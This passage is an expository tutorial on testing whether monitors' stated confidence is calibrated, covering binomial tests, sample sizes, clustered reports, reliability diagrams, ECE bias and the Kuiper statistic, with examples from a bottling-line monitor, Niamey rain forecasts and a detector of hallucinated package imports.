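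Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which inverts a normal approximation to the test, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. That criticism is fair for estimating an unknown rate, but the wider interval has an advantage for testing this claim. If the true rate is exactly 90% and there are 100 reports, the Wilson interval contains it 93.6% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 95.6%.

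The two can also disagree. For 84 out of 100, the Wilson interval ends at 89.9% and just excludes the claim. A tester should report such a result as borderline instead of picking the method that gives the preferred verdict. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for samples below 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

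### How many reports the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a claim that is in fact wrong. For a claimed rate p₀ and a true rate p₁, the number of reports that gives 80% power at the two-sided 5% level is approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The two terms in the numerator allow for chance variation under the claimed and true rates. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.80, the fraction is about 9.25, and squaring it gives about 86 reports. Detecting a true rate of 85% takes about 316 reports, and 87% takes about 843. Halving the gap between the claimed and true rates roughly quadruples the number of reports needed. The exact test rejects slightly less often than this approximation assumes, so it needs a few more reports.

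These counts include only reports at one confidence level, so the number of trials needed to collect them can be far larger. If the bottling monitor is calibrated, about 284 of 316 reports of a change at 90% confidence will be correct. At a base rate of 2%, it takes about 14,000 shifts for 284 real changes to occur, so the test needs at least that many even if the monitor reports every change at exactly 90%. A factory with three shifts a day would need 13 years, so tests of monitors for rare events often rely on simulation or replay.

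### Why passing does not prove calibration

A small test is easy to pass. With 20 reports, a monitor whose true rate is 80% passes four times out of five, and anyone who wanted a favourable result could get one by collecting less data. The interval makes this weakness visible. Its half-width d is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so the number of reports for a chosen half-width is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

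Near 90%, placing the true rate within 5 points takes about 140 reports, and within 2 points about 865.

Dharmarathne and colleagues reverse the burden of proof with an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the expert is not calibrated, and the tester concludes that the expert is calibrated only if the data reject it. The tester first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points. For a 90% claim, the data must rule out both a true rate of 85% or less and one of 95% or more. This is nearly the same as requiring a 90% interval for the true rate to lie between 85% and 95%.

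With 80 or fewer answers, a monitor cannot pass the calibration test outright, however many answers are correct, and a random draw decides the result for some borderline counts. With 100 answers, it passes outright only if exactly 91 are correct, while a random draw decides the result at 90 or 92. A perfectly calibrated monitor would need roughly 320 answers for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 1,900 with a 2-point margin.

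Dharmarathne and colleagues also used data from 21 experts who gave 90% ranges for 16 quantities related to a Japanese programme for geological disposal. They applied the test only to the two experts whose ranges had most often contained the true value. The better of the two had 14 ranges that contained it. That count was borderline, so the test settled the result by a random draw, which went against the expert. Sixteen answers were too few to support a conclusion either way. The researchers conclude that formal calibration tests may be prohibitively expensive for human experts, who usually answer only 10 to 30 such questions. Automated monitors can produce reports far more cheaply, though someone still has to label them.

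With a very large sample, the ordinary test can reject a monitor for an error too small to matter for most decisions. With about 29,000 reports, for example, it has an 80% chance of rejecting a monitor that states 90% confidence and is right 89.5% of the time. Valentin therefore widens the range of passing counts by a tolerance, typically 1 to 5 points.

Valentin describes this as equivalence testing, but the burden of proof remains on the person who doubts the monitor. If a monitor makes 100 reports at 90% confidence and the tolerance is 5 points, Valentin's rule passes it when 78 to 99 of the reports are right. With the same margin, the equivalence test that Dharmarathne and colleagues use passes it outright only when exactly 91 are right. Valentin's rule suits an engineer who wants to avoid rejecting a monitor over a trivial error. A regulator who needs evidence that the monitor is calibrated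 should use the stricter test.

### Grouped reports and several levels

Few monitors state exactly 90% often enough to test that number alone, so testers usually group nearby reports, for example all those from 85% to 95%. The group's accuracy should be compared with its average stated confidence rather than with the midpoint of the range, as *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) sets out. Suppose that 1,500 reports state 86% and 500 state 94%. Their average is 88%, so a calibrated monitor would be right about 1,760 times. Testing against the midpoint of 90%, which implies 1,800 correct reports, would reject this calibrated monitor with a p-value of about 0.003.

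The binomial test still works for a group of reports with different stated confidences if p is their average. The exact variance of the number of correct reports is the sum of c(1 − c) over the reports, where c is each report's stated confidence. This is never larger than the binomial variance at the average, so the test is slightly conservative. However, overstated and understated confidences within a group can cancel out and go undetected.

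Testing several confidence levels raises the chance of rejecting at least one correct claim. Valentin calculates that this chance is about 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests a claim is rejected only if its p-value is at most 0.5%. *T-Cal* (2022) describes using exact binomial tests with a Bonferroni correction for monitors that have a fixed set of stated values. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops rejecting claims at the first p-value that is too large. It also keeps the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%, and it sometimes rejects more claims than Bonferroni.

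Either correction reduces the test's power. At a 0.5% significance level, the range of counts out of 100 that are compatible with 90% widens from 84–95 to 81–97, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 80% falls from 81% to 54%. If only the 90% level matters to a decision, the tester can name it in advance and test it alone at 5%. Tests that cover the whole range of stated confidence remove the need to choose a level, but they belong in the discussion of plots and scores for the full range.

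### Reports that are right or wrong together

The binomial test assumes independent reports. A monitor that reports five times during one incident may make the same mistake five times, which is why the choice of trial matters so much. When the data already contain several reports per incident, the tester can correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of reports per incident, and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same incident. Dividing the number of reports by the design effect gives the number of independent reports that would carry the same information. For 100 reports from 20 incidents, with five reports per incident and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 reports are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. At ρ = 1, the reports from each incident are either all right or all wrong, and the 100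 reports are equivalent to only 20 independent ones.

Adding more reports from the same incidents soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.5, the reports from one incident carry no more information than two independent reports, however many there are, so 20 incidents carry no more than 40. The sample sizes above must be multiplied by the design effect. With five reports per incident and this correlation, detecting a true rate of 80% takes about 260 reports from 52 incidents, instead of 86 independent reports.

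The correlation is rarely known in advance, but we can estimate it from the data. Suppose that all five reports are right in 12 of the 20 incidents, four are right in another 4, three in another 2, and none in the last 2. In total, 82 of the 100 reports are right. If the reports were independent, the p-value would be 0.02 and we would reject the claim of 90%.

Bowyer and colleagues give a formula for a clustered standard error, which accounts for whether reports from the same incident tend to err in the same direction. For every pair of reports within an incident, the formula multiplies their deviations from the average, then adds up the products. Here it raises the standard error from 3.8 to 6.8 points, a design effect of 3.1. The p-value rises to about 0.13, so the test does not reject the claim. The correction is rough with so few incidents. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals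 based on clustered standard errors also did not achieve their stated coverage in small samples.

### A detector of invented software packages

Published results for a code-security monitor show how these complications combine. Language models that write code sometimes import packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) presents a detector that looks up each imported name in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and flags names it cannot find.

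The detector's confidence came from a starting point the researchers chose, not from past results. For its basic rule, that starting point was equivalent to 98 correct flags and 2 wrong ones, which gives 98%. They tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six language models. It raised 225 flags at a stated confidence of about 0.97 to 0.98, of which about 215 (95.6%) were right and 10 were wrong.

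Whether this gap exceeds chance depends on the exact number stated:

| Stated confidence | Expected wrong flags | Chance of 10 or more | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.0% | 6.8 | 14% | 0.28 |
| 97.2% | 6.3 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 98.0% | 4.5 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

The middle row is the best guide, because the average gap of 0.016 that Hillah and colleagues report implies an average stated confidence of about 97.2%. At that value, chance could explain the shortfall. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 92.0% to 97.8%, so the detector could be almost exactly calibrated or wrong nearly three times as often as it states. Detecting a real gap of this size with 80% power would take about 960 independent flags.

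Hillah and colleagues call the confidence well calibrated because the average gap is well below a limit of 0.10. That limit is too loose for a monitor with a stated confidence of 97%. A monitor that was right on 88% of its flags would meet the limit, even though its error rate would be 12%, four times the 3% implied by its stated confidence.

The flags are also far from independent. Nine of the wrong flags came from one model's code, where precision was 73%, compared with at least 97% for each of the other five models. The correct flags cluster as well, because all the truly invented names came from 100 prompts that all six models answered. Even a design effect of 2 would raise the p-value for a stated 98% from 0.03 to above 0.1. The pooled precision of 95.6% depends heavily on the mix of models, and a company that used only the worst model should expect much lower precision.

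A second rule in the same study is an extreme case of clustering. It flags packages that exist but are new and have no named author, with a stated confidence of 30%. It added ten flags, all wrong according to the labels. If the flags were independent, a calibrated monitor would get all ten wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the ten flags concern just two packages, and if each package counts as one verdict, the probability of getting both wrong is 49%.

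The labels are another weakness, which a larger sample would not fix. Hillah and colleagues defined the true answer using the same registry lookup that the detector uses to raise its main flags. They acknowledge that a plain detector built on this lookup scores 100% by construction. If an attacker had already registered an invented name, the lookup would find it, the detector's main rule would not flag it, and the missing flag would count as correct.

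## Testing the whole range of stated confidence

A binomial test of the bottling monitor's 90% reports checks only that level, though the monitor might state anything from 1% to 98% on an ordinary day. Engineers could test every level separately, but correcting for the number of tests makes each one less likely to detect a mismatch. Forecasters usually start instead with a reliability diagram, which plots how often the event occurred against the stated probability.

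### Building a reliability diagram

Suppose engineers replay 200 recorded shifts through the monitor after adding a change to 74 of them. At the end of each shift, they record the monitor's stated probability that the process has changed. They sort the shifts into five groups by this probability and average the probabilities within each group. They then divide the number of changed shifts in each group by the total number of shifts in that group to get the observed frequency.

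| Stated probability | Reports | Average stated | Changes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 80 | 6% | 8 | 10% |
| 20–40% | 30 | 30% | 9 | 30% |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 9 | 45% |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% |
| 80–100% | 40 | 92% | 30 | 75% |

Each group is one point on the diagram. The top group's point is at 92% on the horizontal axis and 75% on the vertical. A calibrated monitor's points would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance scatter, so a point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the error for that group.

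In this table the lowest point lies above the diagonal and the highest two lie well below it. The points follow a line flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence, because the stated probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify. An underconfident monitor produces a line steeper than the diagonal. For example, the event might occur in 10% of the cases where the monitor states 30% and in 90% of those where it states 70%. If the line is completely flat, the event is equally common whatever the monitor states, so the monitor has no discrimination. The height of that line is the base rate. If every point lies below the diagonal, the stated probabilities are too high throughout, as happens when a monitor overestimates how common changes are.

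The diagram should also show the number of reports in each group, usually as a small bar chart along the bottom. Without these counts, a point based on five reports looks as trustworthy as one based on 500. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives an example with two methods of correcting a model's confidence. One method looked clearly worse in the reliability diagrams at a confidence of about 0.2, but the model almost never stated a confidence near 0.2, so the apparent fault hardly mattered.

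The counts also allow a binomial test of each point. In the top group, a calibrated monitor would be right about 37 times in 40. This monitor was right 30 times, which gives a p-value of about 0.002, below the Bonferroni limit of 0.01 for five groups. Chance could explain the gaps in the other four groups.

### Probability of the event or confidence in the label

The horizontal axis above is the probability that the event is present. Machine-learning papers often plot confidence in the chosen label instead. *Socrates Loss* (2026) defines this version, in which each point compares the average confidence of a group of predictions with the share of those predictions that were correct.

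With two labels, the monitor's confidence in the one it chooses is at least 50%, so all the points lie in the right half of the diagram. A 6% chance of a change is counted as 94% confidence in "no change". Points fall below the diagonal when the monitor is overconfident and above it when the monitor is underconfident, whichever label it chose.

To redraw the bottling data this way, the engineers need to split the middle group. Suppose ten of its reports stated 45%, with four changes, and ten stated 55%, with five changes.

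| Confidence in the label | Reports | Average confidence | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 | 55% |
| 60–80% | 60 | 70% | 39 | 65% |
| 80–100% | 120 | 93% | 102 | 85% |

The monitor still looks overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in the top group has shrunk from 17 points to 8. This group now combines 40 reports of a change, which were right 75% of the time, with 80 reports of no change, which were right 90% of the time. A technician who responds to alarms needs the 75% figure, which appears only on the diagram of event probability. The confidence diagram suits a system that treats both labels alike, for example by sending every verdict below 80% confidence to a reviewer.

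### How the groups change the picture

The choice of five equal-width groups was arbitrary. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows how much such a choice can matter, using rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, over the 92 days from July to September 2016. One of the forecasts, EMOS, is a statistically corrected version of the European weather centre's forecast.

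Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the EMOS diagram with 9, 10 and 11 groups of equal width, and the three diagrams differ drastically. The one with 10 groups has a sharp upward spike. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, places the spike at a stated probability of about 25%. Someone who saw only the 10-group diagram might conclude that EMOS badly underestimates the chance of rain on days when it states a probability near 25%.

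All three diagrams use the same forecasts and weather, but they group the days differently. A forecast of 25% falls in a group that runs from 22% to 33% with nine groups, from 20% to 30% with ten, and from 18% to 27% with eleven. When 92 days are split into ten groups, each group has about nine days on average, so one more rainy day moves a typical point by about 11 percentage points. The point for a group with fewer days moves even more, and Dimitriadis and colleagues give the spike as an example of what happens in small groups.

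Groups with equal numbers of reports avoid nearly empty groups, but when several forecasts have exactly the same value at the edge of a group, a small change in the rule can move all of them together. Dimitriadis and colleagues also show that a fixed number of groups generally gives a biased curve however much data there is. For groups of equal size, the error falls fastest when the number of groups grows with the cube root of the number of reports. This theory describes only the rate of growth, so it doesn't determine the best number of groups for a particular dataset. Using the cube root itself would give about five groups for 92 days and six for 200 shifts.

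### Letting the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that removes the choice. It assumes only that the event does not become less frequent as the stated probability rises, and it finds the non-decreasing curve that fits the outcomes with the smallest squared error. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and a simple procedure called pooling adjacent violators computes it. The procedure works by hand on eight shifts, sorted by stated probability, with 1 for a change and 0 for no change:

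| Stated probability | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Each shift starts as its own group. From left to right, the frequency first falls between 20% and 30%, where the outcome changes from 1 to 0. The procedure merges these two shifts into a group with frequency 1/2. The outcome at 40% is 0, which is below 1/2, so that shift joins the group and the frequency becomes 1/3.

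The outcomes at 60% and 70% are both 1, so nothing needs merging until the 0 at 80%. Merging 70% with 80% gives 1/2, which is lower than the 1 at 60%, so the procedure merges all three shifts and gets a frequency of 2/3. The last outcome is 1. The frequencies now rise from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the procedure stops.

Each level stretch of the curve is a group, and its height is the group's observed frequency. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to the Niamey data, using the weather centre's uncorrected forecast, which combines 52 runs of a weather model. The method put stated probabilities from 17% to 38% in one group, where it rained on 12.5% of days, and those from 40% to 81% in another, where it rained on 48.1%. Users could therefore learn very little about the chance of rain from much of the variation in the stated probability.

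The curve cannot follow every chance variation in the data, because each level needs enough cases to produce a fraction different from the others. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact maximum number of levels for outcomes coded 0 or 1. The maximum is 19 levels for 92 cases and 31 for 200.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than fixed or equal-sized groups at almost every setting. The exception was when the true curve was nearly flat, where using very few groups was slightly more accurate.

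CORP's assumption that the curve never falls can hide a real fault at the top of a monitor's range. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that practitioners already dismiss falling curves as artifacts, but a monitor could really be less accurate at its highest confidence levels, perhaps because one unusual kind of input produces extreme scores. Suppose 50 reports at 70% confidence are right 80% of the time, and 50 at 95% are right 60% of the time. CORP merges the two groups and shows both as right 70% of the time. The 95% reports then appear overconfident by 25 points instead of 35, and the 70% reports appear perfectly calibrated. A tester who sees a long flat stretch at the top of the curve should therefore check the raw counts there.

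### Consistency bands

Even a calibrated forecaster's curve strays from the diagonal by chance, and a consistency band shows how far. Dimitriadis and Jordan describe how to simulate this band in *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, the manual for the CORP software. The software resamples the stated probabilities with replacement and generates outcomes as if each probability were correct, so a report of 30% gets an outcome of 1 with probability 0.3. It then fits a new curve to these outcomes and repeats the process, by default 100 times. At each stated probability, the 90% band covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves.

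Where the real curve leaves the band, chance is a poor explanation for the gap at that stated probability. But the 90% applies to each point separately, so a calibrated forecaster has about a 10% chance of falling outside the band at any one point and a larger chance of falling outside it somewhere along the curve. Leaving the band briefly is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. The bands also assume independent cases, so they are too narrow if several reports come from one incident.

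The same software can instead draw a confidence band around the fitted curve. This band estimates where the true frequency lies, so it is useful for finding out how often the monitor is right when it states 90% confidence, while the consistency band is useful for testing whether the data are inconsistent with calibration.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A diagram cannot easily rank two monitors, because one may be better calibrated while the other discriminates better. The Brier score combines both qualities in one number, and CORP splits it exactly:

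mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The calculation uses the mean scores of three sets of forecasts on the same cases: the original probabilities, the fitted frequencies that replace them, and the base rate stated for every case. Miscalibration is how much the fitted frequencies improve on the score of the original probabilities, and discrimination is how much they improve on the score of the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate's score, which is r(1 − r) for a base rate r and depends only on the events.

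For the 200 shifts, the calculation is short if each report counts as its group's average. The observed frequencies already rise from group to group, so there is nothing to pool. Miscalibration is then the average squared gap between stated and observed values, weighted by the number of reports:

(80 × 0.04² + 30 × 0² + 20 × 0.05² + 30 × 0.10² + 40 × 0.17²) / 200 = 0.008

Discrimination is the same kind of average, taken over the gaps between the observed frequencies and the base rate of 0.37, and it comes to 0.067. Uncertainty is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. The mean score is 0.008 − 0.067 + 0.233 = 0.174. The 40 reports in the top group account for about 70% of the miscalibration. Replacing the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies would improve the score only to 0.166. Most of what remains therefore comes from the monitor's limited ability to tell changed shifts from unchanged ones.

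This sum is exact for the group averages, but the score of the original 200 probabilities would differ slightly. Giving each distinct probability its own group would not help. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that if all stated values differ, each group contains one case and the whole score counts as miscalibration. Isotonic regression avoids this by merging cases.

Dimitriadis and colleagues give the split for the four Niamey forecasts. The extended climatology is a reference forecast, and the logistic forecast is a purely statistical one. Uncertainty is 0.244 for all four because they cover the same days.

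| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |
| EMOS | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Extended climatology | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| Uncorrected weather centre forecast | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |

The uncorrected forecast scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate (0.266 against 0.244). Yet it discriminated better than EMOS, and its poor score comes from miscalibration, which forecasters can often correct using past data. EMOS and the logistic forecast are about equally well calibrated, so the logistic forecast scores better almost entirely because it discriminates better.

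Chance inflates the miscalibration part, because the curve is fitted to random variation in the same data used to calculate the score. In the example of eight shifts, miscalibration is 0.056 and discrimination is 0.083, but eight outcomes are far too few to support either figure. This problem has less effect on comparisons between forecasts on the same days, although 92 days is still a small sample for differences of a few thousandths.

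### Expected calibration error and its bias

The most common single number in machine-learning papers is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the absolute gaps in the reliability diagram, weighting each group by its share of the reports:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency_b − average stated_b|

Here n_b is the number of reports in group b and n is the total. For the 200 shifts, the ECE is (80 × 0.04 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.17) / 200 = 0.07. The stated probability was off by 7 percentage points on average, as measured with these groups.

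The ECE is hard to interpret because it uses the absolute value of each gap. If chance puts one group 5 points above the diagonal and another 5 points below it, the two gaps add up instead of cancelling. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated monitor makes 20 reports at 90% in each group. It should be right 18 times per group, but chance will often make it 16, 17, 19 or 20. The average distance from 18 is 1.03 reports, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.05 although the monitor's true error is zero. Adding more groups of 20 doesn't help, because each has the same expected gap. With 80 reports per group, the expected ECE falls to about 0.027, and reducing it to 0.01 requires nearly 600 per group.

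Roelofs, Cain and colleagues found the same effect with more realistic confidence scores in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, using 200 cases and 15 equal-width groups each time, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models, so it can make a good monitor look no better than a mediocre one.

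More groups generally mean more bias. For a calibrated model whose probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives an expected squared calibration error of approximately K/(6n), where K is the number of groups and n is the number of reports. For ten groups and 200 reports, this is 0.0083, which corresponds to a typical gap of 9 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy.

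Grouping can also make the ECE too low. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors within a group can cancel out. If 50 reports at 82% confidence are right 92% of the time, and 50 at 98% are right 88% of the time, a single group from 80% to 100% has an average confidence and an accuracy of 90%, so its gap is zero. Merging all 200 bottling reports into one group would lower the ECE from 0.07 to 0.038. An ECE therefore means little without the number of groups and reports behind it, and a limit such as "ECE below 0.05" gives a vendor a reason to use few groups.

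Of the several corrections that exist, Roelofs and colleagues recommend groups with equal numbers of reports and one of two estimators. The debiased estimator subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would produce, approximately o(1 − o)/(n_b − 1) for an observed frequency o. In the bottling data, that part accounts for 0.005 of the 0.008 miscalibration. The other estimator, which Roelofs and colleagues devised, increases the number of groups until the observed frequencies no longer rise steadily from one group to the next. It did better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models but worse for perfectly calibrated ones.

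The bias can also lead to wrong decisions. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods for correcting confidence on each of ten image classifiers, using a curve fitted to the data as the reference for which method worked best. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the same method as the reference for only three classifiers, while choosing by their estimator did so for seven. The reference is a better-founded measure but still an estimate, so agreeing with it does not prove that the chosen method was best.

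*V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction from one part of the data and measures how much it improves predictions on the rest. A correction that only fits noise will not help on new cases, so a poor fit makes the estimate of calibration error too low rather than too high.

The simplest remedy is to report the ECE next to the value a calibrated monitor would show with the same groups and counts. For the 200 shifts, this value is about 0.044, and a calibrated monitor would reach 0.07 roughly one time in twenty. The observed 0.07 is therefore only moderate evidence of miscalibration, although the binomial test gave strong evidence of a fault in the top group.

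### Testing without groups

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, argue for abandoning groups. They sort the reports by stated probability and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and stated probability:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (outcome_j − stated_j), summed over the k lowest reports

A plot of C_k against k/n is nearly flat for a calibrated monitor. A steady rise means events were more common than stated over that range, and a fall means they were less common. The slope gives the size of the error. Errors among the low probabilities shift the rest of the line up or down but don't change its slope, so they don't affect how the rest of the line is read.

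In the bottling data, the lowest group had 8 changes, and the stated probabilities implied 4.8, so the running total rises to 3.2. It stays there through the next group, then falls by 1 in the middle group, by 3 in the group after it and by 6.8 in the top group, ending at −7.6. Dividing by 200 puts the line's peak at 0.016 and its end at −0.038. The last stretch falls by 0.034 over one fifth of the reports, a slope of −0.17, which is the 17-point gap in the top group.

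The Kuiper statistic is the distance from the highest to the lowest point of this line, including its start at zero. It equals the largest total error over any continuous range of stated probabilities. If the line doesn't go beyond these group totals along the way, the statistic is 10.8/200, or 0.054.

To judge whether that exceeds chance, the tester divides by σ, the standard deviation of the line's final value for a calibrated monitor:

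σ = √(Σ stated × (1 − stated)) / n

For the 200 shifts, σ is 0.025 and the ratio is about 2.2. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that a calibrated monitor has an average ratio of about 1.6 in large samples. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2022) gives the full distribution, in which a calibrated monitor's ratio exceeds about 2.5 only 5% of the time. The p-value is about 0.12, so the test does not reject calibration.

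The Kuiper statistic has two advantages over ECE. The tester cannot change it by choosing different groups, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) considers useful when a metric serves to check compliance with regulations. It also approaches zero for a calibrated monitor as the data grow. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that ECE does not if the groups become narrower while the number of reports in each stays limited. (Their ECE weights groups by width instead of by count.)

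However, the example shows that the Kuiper test can miss a fault that a test of the top group finds, because it covers all ranges and the uncertain reports in the middle add a lot of scatter. It would also detect little if a monitor alternated between small overstatements and understatements, because the running total would keep returning to its old level. The plot can also mislead, since purely random lines often seem to drift. Tygert recommends drawing a triangle of height σ at the start of the line for scale and trusting only long, steep stretches. Like the consistency bands, the p-value assumes independent outcomes.

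### Choosing a summary

These methods answer different questions about the same reports:

| Question | Result to report |
|---|---|
| At which stated probabilities is the monitor wrong? | CORP diagram with counts and consistency bands |
| How often is an alarm at 90% or more right? | Number of such reports, share correct and an interval |
| Which of two monitors gives better probabilities? | Brier scores on the same cases, split into three parts |
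| Is there any miscalibration across the range? | Kuiper statistic, with its p-value |
| How does the monitor compare with published results? | ECE, with the groups, the counts and the value expected from a calibrated monitor |

The share correct among high-confidence reports needs its own line because an average over all reports can hide a serious fault there. Suppose a monitor states 2% on 950 shifts, 19 of which contain a change, and 95% on another 50 shifts, 25 of which contain one. The 2% reports match the actual rate exactly, but the 95% reports are right only half the time. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.02, which most readers would take to mean excellent calibration. But a technician who responds only to the 95% reports finds nothing wrong on half the visits.

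The Kuiper statistic is just as small in this case, at 0.0225, but it is 4.9 times σ, so its p-value would reveal the problem. A small statistic can therefore be statistically significant, and a report should include both its size and its p-value.

Some researchers give the maximum calibration error, which *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) defines as the largest gap in any group. For this monitor it is 0.45, which reveals the fault. But the largest gap is often in the group with the fewest reports, where chance alone can produce it. Choosing the range to test in advance, as with a single confidence level, is more reliable than searching for the worst group afterwards.

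### Calibration within subgroups

A monitor can also be miscalibrated on one subgroup when every stated probability looks right overall. Suppose the monitor covers two bottling lines and is right on 180 of its 200 reports at 90% confidence. It is right on 143 of 150 reports (95%) on the newer line and 37 of 50 (74%) on the older line. A calibrated monitor would get 37 or fewer right out of 50 only about 0.1% of the time. The 90% point on the combined diagram is exactly on the diagonal, but neither line's staff can rely on that figure.

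If the older line later produces a larger share of the reports, the combined accuracy will fall even though the monitor has not changed. Testers should therefore draw separate diagrams for subgroups likely to differ, such as sites, types of event or monitored AI models.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, automate this search. They calculate the Kuiper statistic for the whole population and for up to 1,000 subgroups, which a program creates by repeatedly splitting the data on characteristics such as household size. In one example, a model predicted which California households owned a tablet computer. After correction by isotonic regression, the Kuiper statistic for the whole test set was 0.0037. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.0045, so the overall result gave no sign of miscalibration.

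The worst subgroup had a size-adjusted value of 0.0174. This is about six times σ, more than chance would normally produce even in the worst of 1,000 subgroups. The comparison is approximate, because the program allowed subgroups with as few as ten households and the theory behind σ assumes large samples.

Adjusting for subgroup size is essential because small subgroups have large gaps by chance. Guy and colleagues divide each subgroup's statistic by its own σ and multiply it by the σ of the whole population. Without this step, the largest subgroup value rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after the model was corrected, even though the model was much better calibrated overall. A perfectly calibrated model would have had an average value of about 0.19 in the subgroup that produced the 0.53, so much of that value was noise.

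## Why fast detection does not show that confidence is calibrated

Every test described so far compares stated probabilities with outcomes, but designers of change detectors usually publish how soon the alarm follows a change and how long the monitor runs on a normal process before a false alarm. A monitor can do well on both measures and still state 90% confidence in alarms that are right only half the time.

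### Detection delay and the time to a false alarm

Suppose the bottling monitor takes one reading a minute. The process changes at minute 200 and the alarm comes at minute 212, so the detection delay is 12 minutes. The delay is T − τ, where T is the time of the alarm and τ is the changepoint. An alarm at minute 150 would be false, and that trial would have no delay.

The mean detection delay is the average delay over trials in which the alarm comes after the change. It depends on when the change happens, and *Sequential Change Detection Revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) compares three ways of dealing with this. Shiryaev's measure treats the changepoint as random, with a known distribution, and averages over it. Pollak's measure uses the changepoint with the longest average delay. Lorden's measure also assumes the least favourable readings before the change. For the same detector, Lorden's figure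 is at least as long as Pollak's, which is at least as long as Shiryaev's, so a vendor who quotes a mean delay of 12 minutes should name the measure.

Moustakides argues that Lorden's measure, though it looks too pessimistic, suits most practical problems better than the other two. Those two assume that the time of the change does not depend on the earlier readings, but a valve that is about to fail may already have been overfilling bottles slightly. Simulations that start the change at an arbitrary minute make the same assumption, so they tend to favour detectors designed around it.

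The mean time to a false alarm is the average time until the first alarm on a process that never changes. At one reading a minute, a mean of 10,080 readings is about one false alarm per week of normal running. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both this time and the detection delay. Designers therefore usually set a minimum mean time to a false alarm, γ, and look for the detector that meets it with the shortest mean delay.

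CUSUM, a detector Page proposed in 1954, achieves this aim under Lorden's measure if the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. It keeps a running number Y. At each reading, it raises Y to 1 if Y is below 1, multiplies Y by the reading's likelihood ratio, and sounds the alarm if the result reaches a threshold. Y can be 500 or 5,000, so it is not a probability. Any percentage on a CUSUM display comes from an added conversion, which the theory behind the detector's speed does not cover.

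The theory also assumes an unlimited supply of readings, but a production line that makes one product a minute for eight hours provides only 480. Han, Tsung and Xian (2019) use this example in *Optimal Sequential Tests for Monitoring Changes in the Distribution of Finite Observation*. They show that when readings are limited, CUSUM and four related rules are not optimal with a fixed threshold, and that the best threshold varies during the day. Two alarms on the same day can therefore be based on different amounts of evidence and deserve different confidence, even if each comes 12 minutes after a change.

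### Rescaling the score leaves every delay unchanged

Let S_t be a monitor's score at time t, and suppose that it raises an alarm the first time S_t reaches a threshold h. Now take any function g that always increases, display g(S_t) instead of S_t, and move the threshold to g(h). Because g preserves order,

g(S_t) ≥ g(h) exactly when S_t ≥ h.

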